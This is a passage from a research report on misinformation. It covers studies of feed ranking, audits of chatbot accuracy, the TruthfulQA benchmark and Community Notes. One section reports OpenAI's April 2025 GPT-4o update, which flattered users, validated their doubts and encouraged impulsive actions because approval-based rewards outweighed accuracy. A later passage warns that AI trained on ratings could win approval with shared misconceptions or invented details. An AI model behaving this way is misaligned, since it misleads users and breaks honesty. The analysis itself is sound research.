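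The study measured source quality, so it cannot show whether false articles do better than true ones from the same site. Users who always link to sites of similar quality had little influence on the estimate. The data also leave out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where the pattern could differ. Although the comparison holds the user constant, people may write more provocative comments when they link to a provocative site, and some of the reactions may be to the comment.

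### Audits of ranked feeds

To find out what ranking adds, researchers need to compare a person's ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without ranking. A team working without Twitter's cooperation did this in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

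The algorithm, which predicted users' reactions to tweets, selected angrier and more hostile political content. Of the political tweets in the ranked feeds, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38%. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one.

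This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge, as the theory of impulses predicts. It is only indirect evidence about truth, because nobody checked whether the tweets were accurate, and an angry tweet can be correct. The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts that the user didn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effects of ordering tweets and recommending new accounts.

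Ranking by stated preferences would not necessarily favor truth either. When the researchers reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This fits the concern that partisans may prefer what flatters their side even on reflection.

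European fact-checkers have measured accuracy directly, although without a chronological feed for comparison. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the nonprofit and its partners sampled posts from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025 on topics such as health and the war in Ukraine, favoring widely viewed ones, and had professional fact-checkers judge them. They also compared how many interactions low-credibility and high-credibility accounts received per post for every 1,000 followers.

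| Platform | Sampled posts with false or misleading claims | Interactions per follower, low-credibility compared with high-credibility accounts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | about 2 times |
| Facebook | 15% | about 9 times |
| YouTube | 12% | about 11 times |
| X | 11% | about 10 times |
| Instagram | 8% | about 4 times |
| LinkedIn | 1% | no significant difference |

Science Feedback calls the ratio in the last column a "misinformation premium" and treats it as a feature of how platforms amplify content. The data do not establish this, because they compare different accounts, not ranked and unranked feeds. Dividing by followers corrects for an account's size only if interactions rise in proportion to followers. For example, a newspaper with 2 million followers and 2,000 interactions per post gets 1 interaction per 1,000 followers, while an account with 20,000 followers and 200 interactions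 per post gets 10. The smaller account then has a tenfold "premium", although its posts get a tenth as many interactions.

The follower count is an especially poor baseline on TikTok, where most views come from recommendations rather than followers. That may be why TikTok has one of the lowest ratios despite having the highest share of misleading posts. The ratio on X rose from about 4 to about 10 between Science Feedback's two measurements, so it may not be a stable property of the platform. These ratios are not comparable with Mosleh and colleagues' 7%, which measures the difference when the same person posts a different link.

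### User preference or algorithm?

Low-quality links tend to get more engagement even without a ranking algorithm. Mosleh and colleagues found this tendency to be particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, and saw a similar pattern on the messaging app Telegram. They suggest that users themselves prefer novel, negative or moralizing content. Algorithms still have some influence on Mastodon, however, because publishers write the same headlines for all platforms, and many have spent years learning what does well in ranked feeds.

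People's preference for some kinds of content could also explain part of what they see on Facebook. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the exposure of all active American adults on the two platforms. According to *STUDY* (AdNews, 2026), a trade-press report on the research, most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from sources users had chosen to follow, and less came from recommendations and reshares. But users may have discovered some of those sources through earlier recommendations, and ranking still determines how often a followed page appears.

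The most direct test of ranking comes from trials that academics and Meta ran during the 2020 US election. Tech Policy Press lists them in *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram for three months. The volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

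In the trial, Meta's ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources compared with a chronological feed, even though it also kept people on the platform longer. One likely reason is that a chronological feed gives more exposure to accounts that post often. Meta's system also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the trial does not show what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

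From around early November 2020, Meta used 63 emergency measures to limit false content in ordinary feeds, as Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney notes in an article the university republished. He cites a reanalysis of one of the trials, which estimates that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in those feeds by about 24%. Ordinary feeds from that period therefore make Meta's usual ranking look better than it is.

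On X, which displays view counts, a user's low-quality links got more views as well as more engagement. But the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement. If ranking turned all the extra engagement into extra views, the two relationships should be closer in strength. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X may have limited the reach of low-quality links, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers.

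Design can still make a large difference. When Allen compared Facebook and Twitter using only false claims that fact-checkers had found on both, the gap between the platforms hardly changed, so differences in the claims' topics do not explain it. He attributes Twitter's higher ratio to its retweet button, which needed only a tap and a confirmation, while sharing on Facebook took more steps. In the 2020 trials, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds also reduced the amount of news they saw from untrustworthy sources. Platforms decide how easily users can spread a post on impulse, and that decision is separate from how they rank posts.

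The evidence suggests that user preference alone could cause the small engagement advantage, and that ranking can increase or reduce it. A system that learns only from reactions will tend to learn this preference. Once a company adds penalties for unreliable sources, its ranked feed can contain less misinformation than a chronological one, but the improvement comes from the penalties, not the engagement signals.

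None of these trials can measure how ranking changes what people post. If a few thousand volunteers switch to a chronological feed, publishers and politicians have no reason to change what they post, because nearly everyone else still uses the ranked feed. The volunteers therefore still see posts written for the ranked feed. Switching off ranking for everyone might gradually change what people post.

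### Whether beliefs change

Survey results are mixed on whether social media users hold more false beliefs. IO+'s *Social media not the only factor for belief in misinformation* (2026) describes a Dutch survey of 8,437 people by the Rathenau Institute. People who spent less than an hour a day on social media had a 22% chance of believing at least one of the survey's false scientific claims, compared with 33% for those who spent more than three hours. The survey found no such relationship among people under 34. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who distrust science may spend more time on social media looking for alternatives.

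Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used stronger data from two American studies, one on the 2020 election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic. Both surveyed the same people repeatedly and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Following the same people over time helps separate the effect of social media from lasting differences between users. But time on a platform is a crude measure of exposure, since two people can spend an hour there and see very different things.

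Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues varied exposure directly in an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020. For half of them, the platforms removed posts from sources that Meta had penalized at least twice over fact-checkers' rulings. This reduced exposure to such sources in the feeds by about 70%. The researchers tracked ten outcomes per platform, such as political polarization, trust in the media, and how far people believed false claims or could distinguish them from true ones. They found no measurable effect on any of the ten.

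AdNews reports that average daily views of untrustworthy content on Facebook were 5.6 without the intervention and 2.6 with it. On Instagram they were 22.9 and 10.6, so views were about 54% lower with the intervention on each platform. The 70% figure applies to the feeds that the researchers changed, so views elsewhere on the platforms may account for the difference.

The intervention was also small. It removed three of the roughly 250 posts Facebook users viewed each day, or slightly more than 1%. Most users saw little untrustworthy content anyway, since it made up only 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 80% of the untrustworthy content on Facebook went to 23% of users.

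An average effect could therefore hide a change among the heaviest users. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect in that group either, but their estimates for it are less precise. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who see a lot of such content already hold strong views and may look for posts that support them. If so, exposure is more a result of their beliefs than a cause, and three months with fewer such posts would be unlikely to change their minds.

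Rizoiu's more serious criticism is about which sources counted as untrustworthy. Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software matched those rulings to many more posts, but a source still counted as trustworthy unless the system had caught it at least twice. Misleading posts can easily escape such a system, especially if they contain no outright falsehood. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged. The volunteers may therefore have kept seeing much of the content most likely to affect their beliefs.

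Meta's figures look so different from Science Feedback's partly because they measure different things, and neither is a good estimate of the other. For Meta's figures, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues counted posts from known repeat offenders as a share of everything in people's feeds, including family photos. About one in 90 posts that the median American user saw on Facebook came from a source with two strikes. For Science Feedback's, European fact-checkers judged individual posts on selected topics and found misleading claims in 15% of the Facebook posts they examined.

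The trial also ran while the emergency measures were in place, so it tested extra cleaning of feeds that Meta had already cleaned. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements relied on Meta's systems, although the lead academics had final control over the text. The result is good evidence that removing known repeat offenders for three months does not produce large, rapid changes in belief. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, or about how public debate changes when false stories influence journalists and politicians.

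Other trials in the 2020 project had similar results. One recruited over 35,000 people and paid about a quarter of them to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. According to Rizoiu's summary, leaving the platforms, removing reshares and changing the feed algorithm each had little effect on people's attitudes in the short run.

By contrast, in a more recent experiment, blocking political leaders on X made people less susceptible to misinformation, according to the title of the preprint that accompanies *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues. Participants used a special app for 28 days around the 2024 US election, and some saw a feed without posts from political leaders. Only 0.40% of the political news in the control group's feeds came from low-credibility sources, so the effect, if it is real, probably has more to do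 with politicians' own claims than with the unreliable websites that the Meta trial targeted.

About half of the participants dropped out, which could distort the result if different kinds of people left each group. Part of any improvement could also reflect greater confidence instead of more accurate beliefs, because the test of written claims gave credit only for correct answers of "definitely true" or "definitely false" and none for "probably". Someone who already doubted a false claim and became more certain it was false would count as less susceptible.

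## Deployed language models: benchmark tests, audits and incidents

False claims from social media can reach a chatbot through its training text or the web pages it finds when searching. Outsiders can rarely inspect either, so they ask the chatbot questions and check its answers. Some use a fixed benchmark, while others write new questions about current rumors. Occasionally a failure attracts so much attention that the company explains it publicly.

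### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA became the standard test for imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions about misconceptions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first. When given the question "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?", GPT-3 replied that it can help.

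The best model in the 2021 tests was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human. The test counts "No comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. The human scores come from one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access.

The decline in truthfulness with model size fits the frequency argument, and was sometimes large. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. But the decline might instead come from some quirk of large models, since Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong.

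Three checks suggest that imitation was the main cause. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones on the original questions, although nobody had selected those questions to make them fail.

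Newer models score much higher, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that this has happened. A model trained on the answers can do well on these misconceptions and still repeat others.

The wording of the answers can also reveal which one is correct. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier researchers found a small classifier could do well on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, using tricks such as picking the odd one out. Lin and colleagues responded in 2025 with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, and current models come close to the human score on it.

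Namjoo and colleagues tested this version with a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. Without the question, it labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped most, because the right response to a myth is often a denial. The researchers also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. Some of that score may reflect knowledge, since a model can often recognize a false statement without the question.

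Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most revealed the correct answer, leaving 476 on which their classifier does barely better than chance. Pruning does not help if a model has memorized the answers, and some of the official answers may be wrong. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to check 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with 7% of the official answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. Small differences between models that score above 90% therefore mean little.

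### Judging a claim and acknowledging a belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Some questions asked whether a statement was true. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the models' average accuracy was as follows:

| Models | True statements | False statements |
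|---|---|---|
| Released before May 2024 | 84.8% | 71.5% |
| Released in May 2024 or later | 91.1% | 91.5% |

The older models were more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one. The newer models did not have this bias, but they still misjudged about one false statement in twelve. This rate may not hold for disputed rumors, because the statements were clear-cut. The "newer" group also starts with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

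Other questions had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%; it is an open Chinese model. The models tended to correct the user's claim instead of answering the question. They did much better on "Mary believes that X", where a false X lowered the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%.

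*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) argues that models can mostly separate belief from fact, but fail here because they check whether the claim is true instead of answering the question about belief. The study tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models acknowledged a false belief 48.3% of the time. An instruction not to fact-check raised this to 80.7%, and an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The study did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

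Correcting a user who only wants to be quoted accurately is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, the error earlier models made when users asked for agreement. University of Waterloo's *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds* describes a test of GPT-3 on more than 1,200 statements. GPT-3 agreed with between 4.8% and 26% of the false ones, depending on the category, and was more likely to agree when a statement began with "I think". A model's error rate therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

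### Audits with false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news instead of long-debunked misconceptions. In January 2026, it tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 such claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

NewsGuard's best-known result is a comparison between August 2024 and August 2025, announced in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The first two rows are NewsGuard's figures, and the other two follow from them:

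| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Share of answers that repeated the claim | 26% | 35% |

The headline is accurate, but the chatbots also gave more good answers than before. Much of the increase in answers repeating the claim came from questions they would previously have declined. Among the answers they gave, the share that repeated the claim rose from 26% to 35%, which is far from double. This comparison is still imperfect, because the questions they declined in 2024 may have been the hardest. Some other NewsGuard reports, including *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), count a refusal as a failure, so NewsGuard's percentages are not all comparable.

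The small number of claims adds uncertainty. Suppose nearly every chatbot fails on some claims and hardly any fail on others, so that the failure rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An average over 10 claims would then have a standard error of about 8 points, so a different choice of claims could account for the entire drop from 35% to 28%.

Scores for individual chatbots are also imprecise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of cases in August 2025 and Gemini in 16.67%. These percentages match 3 and 5 failures in 30 prompts, so the difference would be two answers.

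*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a newer test that compared chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot rejected the premise.

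On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than the search engines, even though the standard was lenient toward search engines. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the narrative at all, while a page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it gave false information.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected to the method, arguing that many "failed" responses contained useful context and links and that people rarely ask such questions. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has audited some of the same models on similar claims and found a range of failure rates similar to NewsGuard's.

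### Errors from training and errors from retrieved pages

A chatbot with live search sends a query to a search engine, adds text from the pages it finds to its prompt, and writes an answer from the combined text. A false answer can therefore come from what the model learned in training or from a page it retrieved.

The best-known copied error comes from Google's AI Overviews. In 2024, when a user asked how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, the summary suggested adding glue to the sauce, repeating an old Reddit joke. This is unlikely to be an imitative falsehood, because very few people recommend glue on pizza. A model relying on what people usually write would have suggested less sauce or more cheese. But the joke addressed the user's exact problem, so a search for relevant text could easily find it. More accurate training text might not have prevented the error. The system needed to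 detect that the page was a joke or that its advice conflicted with everything else the model had learned about food.

The date of a claim can also help identify the source of an error. If a rumor began after a model's training ended, the model cannot have learned it in training. All the narratives in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so for many of the models the falsehoods probably came from retrieved pages or from the question itself, since a chatbot can accept a false premise without finding any page that supports it.

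In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote from same-day BBC stories in six languages for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The models' training had ended before the test began. In one comparison, they answered 89–97% of questions correctly with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so even without search the models could often work out the likely answer from background knowledge. When the researchers removed the options in a separate test, accuracy fell by an average of 16–17%.

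Most of the wrong answers in the main test had little to do with false pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes 38.8% of the errors to failing to find relevant material and 32.7% to using a page on the same subject with different facts. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The answer counts as wrong because it doesn't match the article, although the other figure may have been a reasonable estimate. These results show that chatbots often miss the intended source, but they don't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims from unreliable pages.

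A further test put one false detail into each question. Accuracy on the original questions had been between 88% and 96% for the four models tested. On the altered ones it ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. Noticing the false detail and finding the right answer turned out to be partly separate abilities:

| Model | Flagged the false detail | Gave the correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
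| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Grok 4 often found the correct facts without pointing out that the question was based on a mistaken belief. A user who reads only the answer would get accurate information but might keep that belief.

NewsGuard blames live search for the rise in chatbots' false answers between 2024 and 2025, arguing that propagandists plant claims on obscure websites, in social media posts and in machine-written articles for chatbots to find. This is plausible because the only pages that mention a new rumor may be the ones spreading it. But the chatbots gained web access and stopped declining questions over the same period, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made answers more accurate for some prompts but spread misinformation in response to others.

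The NPR test suggests that chatbots can use unreliable pages without giving bad answers. The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, yet the chatbots failed less often. Part of their advantage may come from how they evaluate sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Publishing a correction doesn't always keep misinformation out of a model's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models about false claims both before and after it had written about them.

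### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what had happened inside the company around a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

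A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9:

| Weight on user feedback | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.83 |

If two changes each shifted 15% of the weight toward what users like, each would pass a test on its own because the candid answer would still score higher than the flattering one. With both changes in place, the flattering answer would score higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

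Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

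The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and by which answers users prefer. If a model has learned in training to earn approval by flattering people, it will score better on a test that measures approval. The expert testers could notice the problem because they were judging something other than whether they liked the answers.

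OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The theory of engagement suggests that this would help with falsehoods only if users eventually discover them.

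The incident matters because it happened in a product with 500 million weekly users and involved real approval signals, whereas most of the controlled experiments on approval training used simulated audiences. Those experiments are better evidence of cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also gave no figures on whether the update made ChatGPT's factual claims less accurate, so the incident is direct evidence about flattery and validation but only indirect evidence about accuracy.

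### Causes, base rates and human comparison

An audit may measure a chatbot's error accurately but not reveal its cause. Two chatbots can differ in their training text, post-training, search engine and instructions, and their owners can change any of these without announcing it. Citations are limited evidence of the cause, because a model may cite a page that agrees with something it had already learned in training. With full access, an auditor could test whether a suspect page caused the answer by removing the page and rerunning the same question.

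The audits also don't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. NewsGuard's 28% applies to questions about claims chosen because they are false. If one in 200 of all users' questions concerned such a claim, that rate would produce 1,400 false answers per million questions. If one in 2,000 did, it would produce 140. Both frequencies are hypothetical, and the companies that hold the logs would have to measure the real one. These figures also exclude other kinds of error, such as wrong details in answers about true events.

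Incidents are even less representative. The glue answer became famous because it was absurd, and most people who saw it would have known not to follow it. A slightly wrong drug dose would attract much less attention and could do more harm.

It is also unclear whether people would be better informed without chatbots. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got such questions right using ordinary search. That is his opinion, and nobody gave the 30 questions to a class. NPR compared chatbots with pages of links, but a person using those links might open the one good source or stop at the first bad one, and a person using a chatbot might ignore its correction.

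## Trials of crowd-based methods: accuracy ratings and cross-group agreement

Platforms may learn more about what is true if they ask users whether a post is accurate or whether a correction is helpful, instead of relying on likes and shares. They can also combine the answers so that no single like-minded group can decide the result.

### Asking whether a post is accurate

In Pennycook and colleagues' headline survey, people's accuracy judgments separated true headlines from false ones far better than their willingness to share did. Averaging several people's judgments should work even better, because some of their errors cancel out. Jennifer Allen and co-authors tested this in 2021 and found that the ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true or false (as recounted in *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues,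 2022).

Other studies that Wojcik and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, well-informed crowd-workers did worse than professional fact-checkers even with help from an algorithm. In another, a large enough panel of informed laypeople outperformed three expert journalists. Panels will repeat any misconception that most of their members share.

The way a platform picks its raters determines how easily a campaign can capture a panel. Suppose a campaign controls 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 raters. If the platform picks 20 raters at random for each post, there is an 18% chance that at least one belongs to the campaign, and less than a 2% chance that two or more do. If raters choose what to rate, all 1,000 can rate the same post.

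A trust button would let users answer a similar question in the feed itself. Globig and co-authors proposed trust and distrust buttons in 2023, and two of the researchers who studied habitual sharing later tested a trust button in simulations of Facebook. Participants clicked it more often on accurate posts than on inaccurate ones, even when the posts went against their own politics. In another experiment, participants received trusts when they shared something accurate. Those who had received this feedback on 80 posts shared more accurate information and less misinformation than those who had received it on 16.

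The second experiment shows what people can learn from reliable feedback, but feedback on a real platform would be only as reliable as the users who give it. If everyone can see how many trusts a post has, later users may trust it because others did, which adds little new evidence. A group could also agree to trust everything its own side posts and distrust inconvenient facts. The researchers' results are still in an unpublished manuscript, and they report that no major platform has adopted the button.

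### How Community Notes works

Community Notes asks people to rate corrections instead of posts. Twitter began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a one-sided or coordinated group could achieve on its own. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced this rule with a form of bridging-based ranking. Their model predicts each rating as

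predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept i_u measures how generous a rater is in general. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model works out entirely from past ratings. If the two are on the same side, their product is positive and the model expects a higher rating. The note intercept i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint.

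X shows a note to everyone if its intercept is at least 0.40. That was the threshold in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same value. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower counts as not helpful, and notes in between need more ratings.

A simplified example shows what the calculation rewards. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, and raters on side A have a factor of 1 and those on side B a factor of −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Ignoring rater intercepts and a penalty explained below, the best fit is

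i_n = (average rating from side A + average rating from side B) / 2 − 0.3

| Ratings from side A | Ratings from side B | Share of helpful ratings | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.2 | Hidden |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 80% | 0.2 | Hidden |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 100% | 0.7 | Shown |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0% | −0.3 | Not helpful |

Adding six supporters on side A raises the share of helpful ratings from 50% to 80% but doesn't change the intercept. A real note also needs at least five ratings.

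If only side A has rated a note, high ratings could reflect either its quality or its viewpoint. The model handles this with regularization, a penalty on large values. It minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors, 0.15 times the square of each intercept, and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty on factors is one-fifth as large as the penalty on intercepts, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. If four raters on side A give the note a 1 and nobody else rates it, the best fit is an intercept of 0.12 and a factor of 0.58. The note stays hidden, although it would have passed the old 84% rule.

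The method cannot correct a misconception that both sides share. Suppose everyone believes that people use only 10% of their brains. A note that repeats this claim can get four ratings of 1 and an intercept of 0.7, so X would show it. A note that corrects the claim can get four ratings of 0 and an intercept of −0.3, so it would count as not helpful. Agreement between opponents is good evidence against partisan errors, but little evidence against errors unrelated to their disagreement.

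Contributors also have a reason to go along with the expected consensus. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors on X gain "rating impact" when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when they don't. New contributors must earn enough rating impact before they can write notes. These rules discourage careless or hostile rating, but a contributor who knows that both sides are wrong also loses influence by rating accordingly.

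### What notes change

Wojcik and colleagues tested notes on Twitter users outside the program. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%.

The 41% figure is probably too high, because it comes from the same survey the researchers used to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually due partly to chance. When they tested the chosen algorithm again in April 2022, its notes reduced agreement by 26%. The second survey did not include the 84% rule, so it does not show how much of the algorithm's original advantage over that rule was real.

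These surveys measured whether notes changed readers' minds but not whether the notes were true, so a note that persuaded readers with a false statement would have counted as a success. The measure of broad appeal was also imperfect, since nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful but only about half of Republicans did.

In the surveys, notes clearly reduced agreement with a tweet's main claim but had no significant effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that the claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because it speaks to "some larger truth". A platform that collects accuracy ratings may therefore learn more by asking about a specific claim than about a whole post.

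In experiments on Twitter, users randomly assigned to see notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than users who did not see the notes. This is stronger evidence than survey answers, but it covers only what happens after a note appears.

### Delay, coverage and notes written by AI

A note can reduce only the reposts that come after it. If it cuts later reposts by 30% but appears after 80% of the reposts a post would have had without it, it prevents only 6% of the total. Some research suggests that notes on X arrive too late to have much effect in the early stage, when a post spreads fastest. Research by the think tank Demos, cited in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, found that notes were largely invisible to users during the UK riots in summer 2024.

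*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) estimates that only about 10% of notes appear on posts. By October 2024, contributors had written more than 1.28 million notes on over 738,000 posts, an average of 1.7 per post, so the share of posts with a visible note could be higher than 10%. Some of the hidden notes should stay hidden, but others may be accurate corrections that one side dislikes. Bridging works least well on the partisan claims where a correction might be most useful.

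AI could speed up the writing of notes. In 2025, X began letting AI systems submit notes, though human contributors' ratings still determine which ones appear. Researchers have also built a system that writes a single new note for a post that already has several proposed notes. AI can draft a note within seconds and search for neutral wording that both sides will accept. But it cannot shorten the wait for ratings, and a large number of drafts could lengthen that wait by dividing raters' attention.

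Training such a system on helpfulness ratings would also train it to win approval. Approval from both sides is harder to win with partisan flattery, but the system could still win it by repeating misconceptions that both sides share or by inventing details that raters do not check. The ratings would not reveal these errors, so someone would have to check the notes' claims against evidence.

### The Oversight Board on Meta's version

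Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program and introduce community notes on its platforms, building on X's public code. It later asked the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out if it expanded community notes abroad. The Board replied on March 26, 2026.

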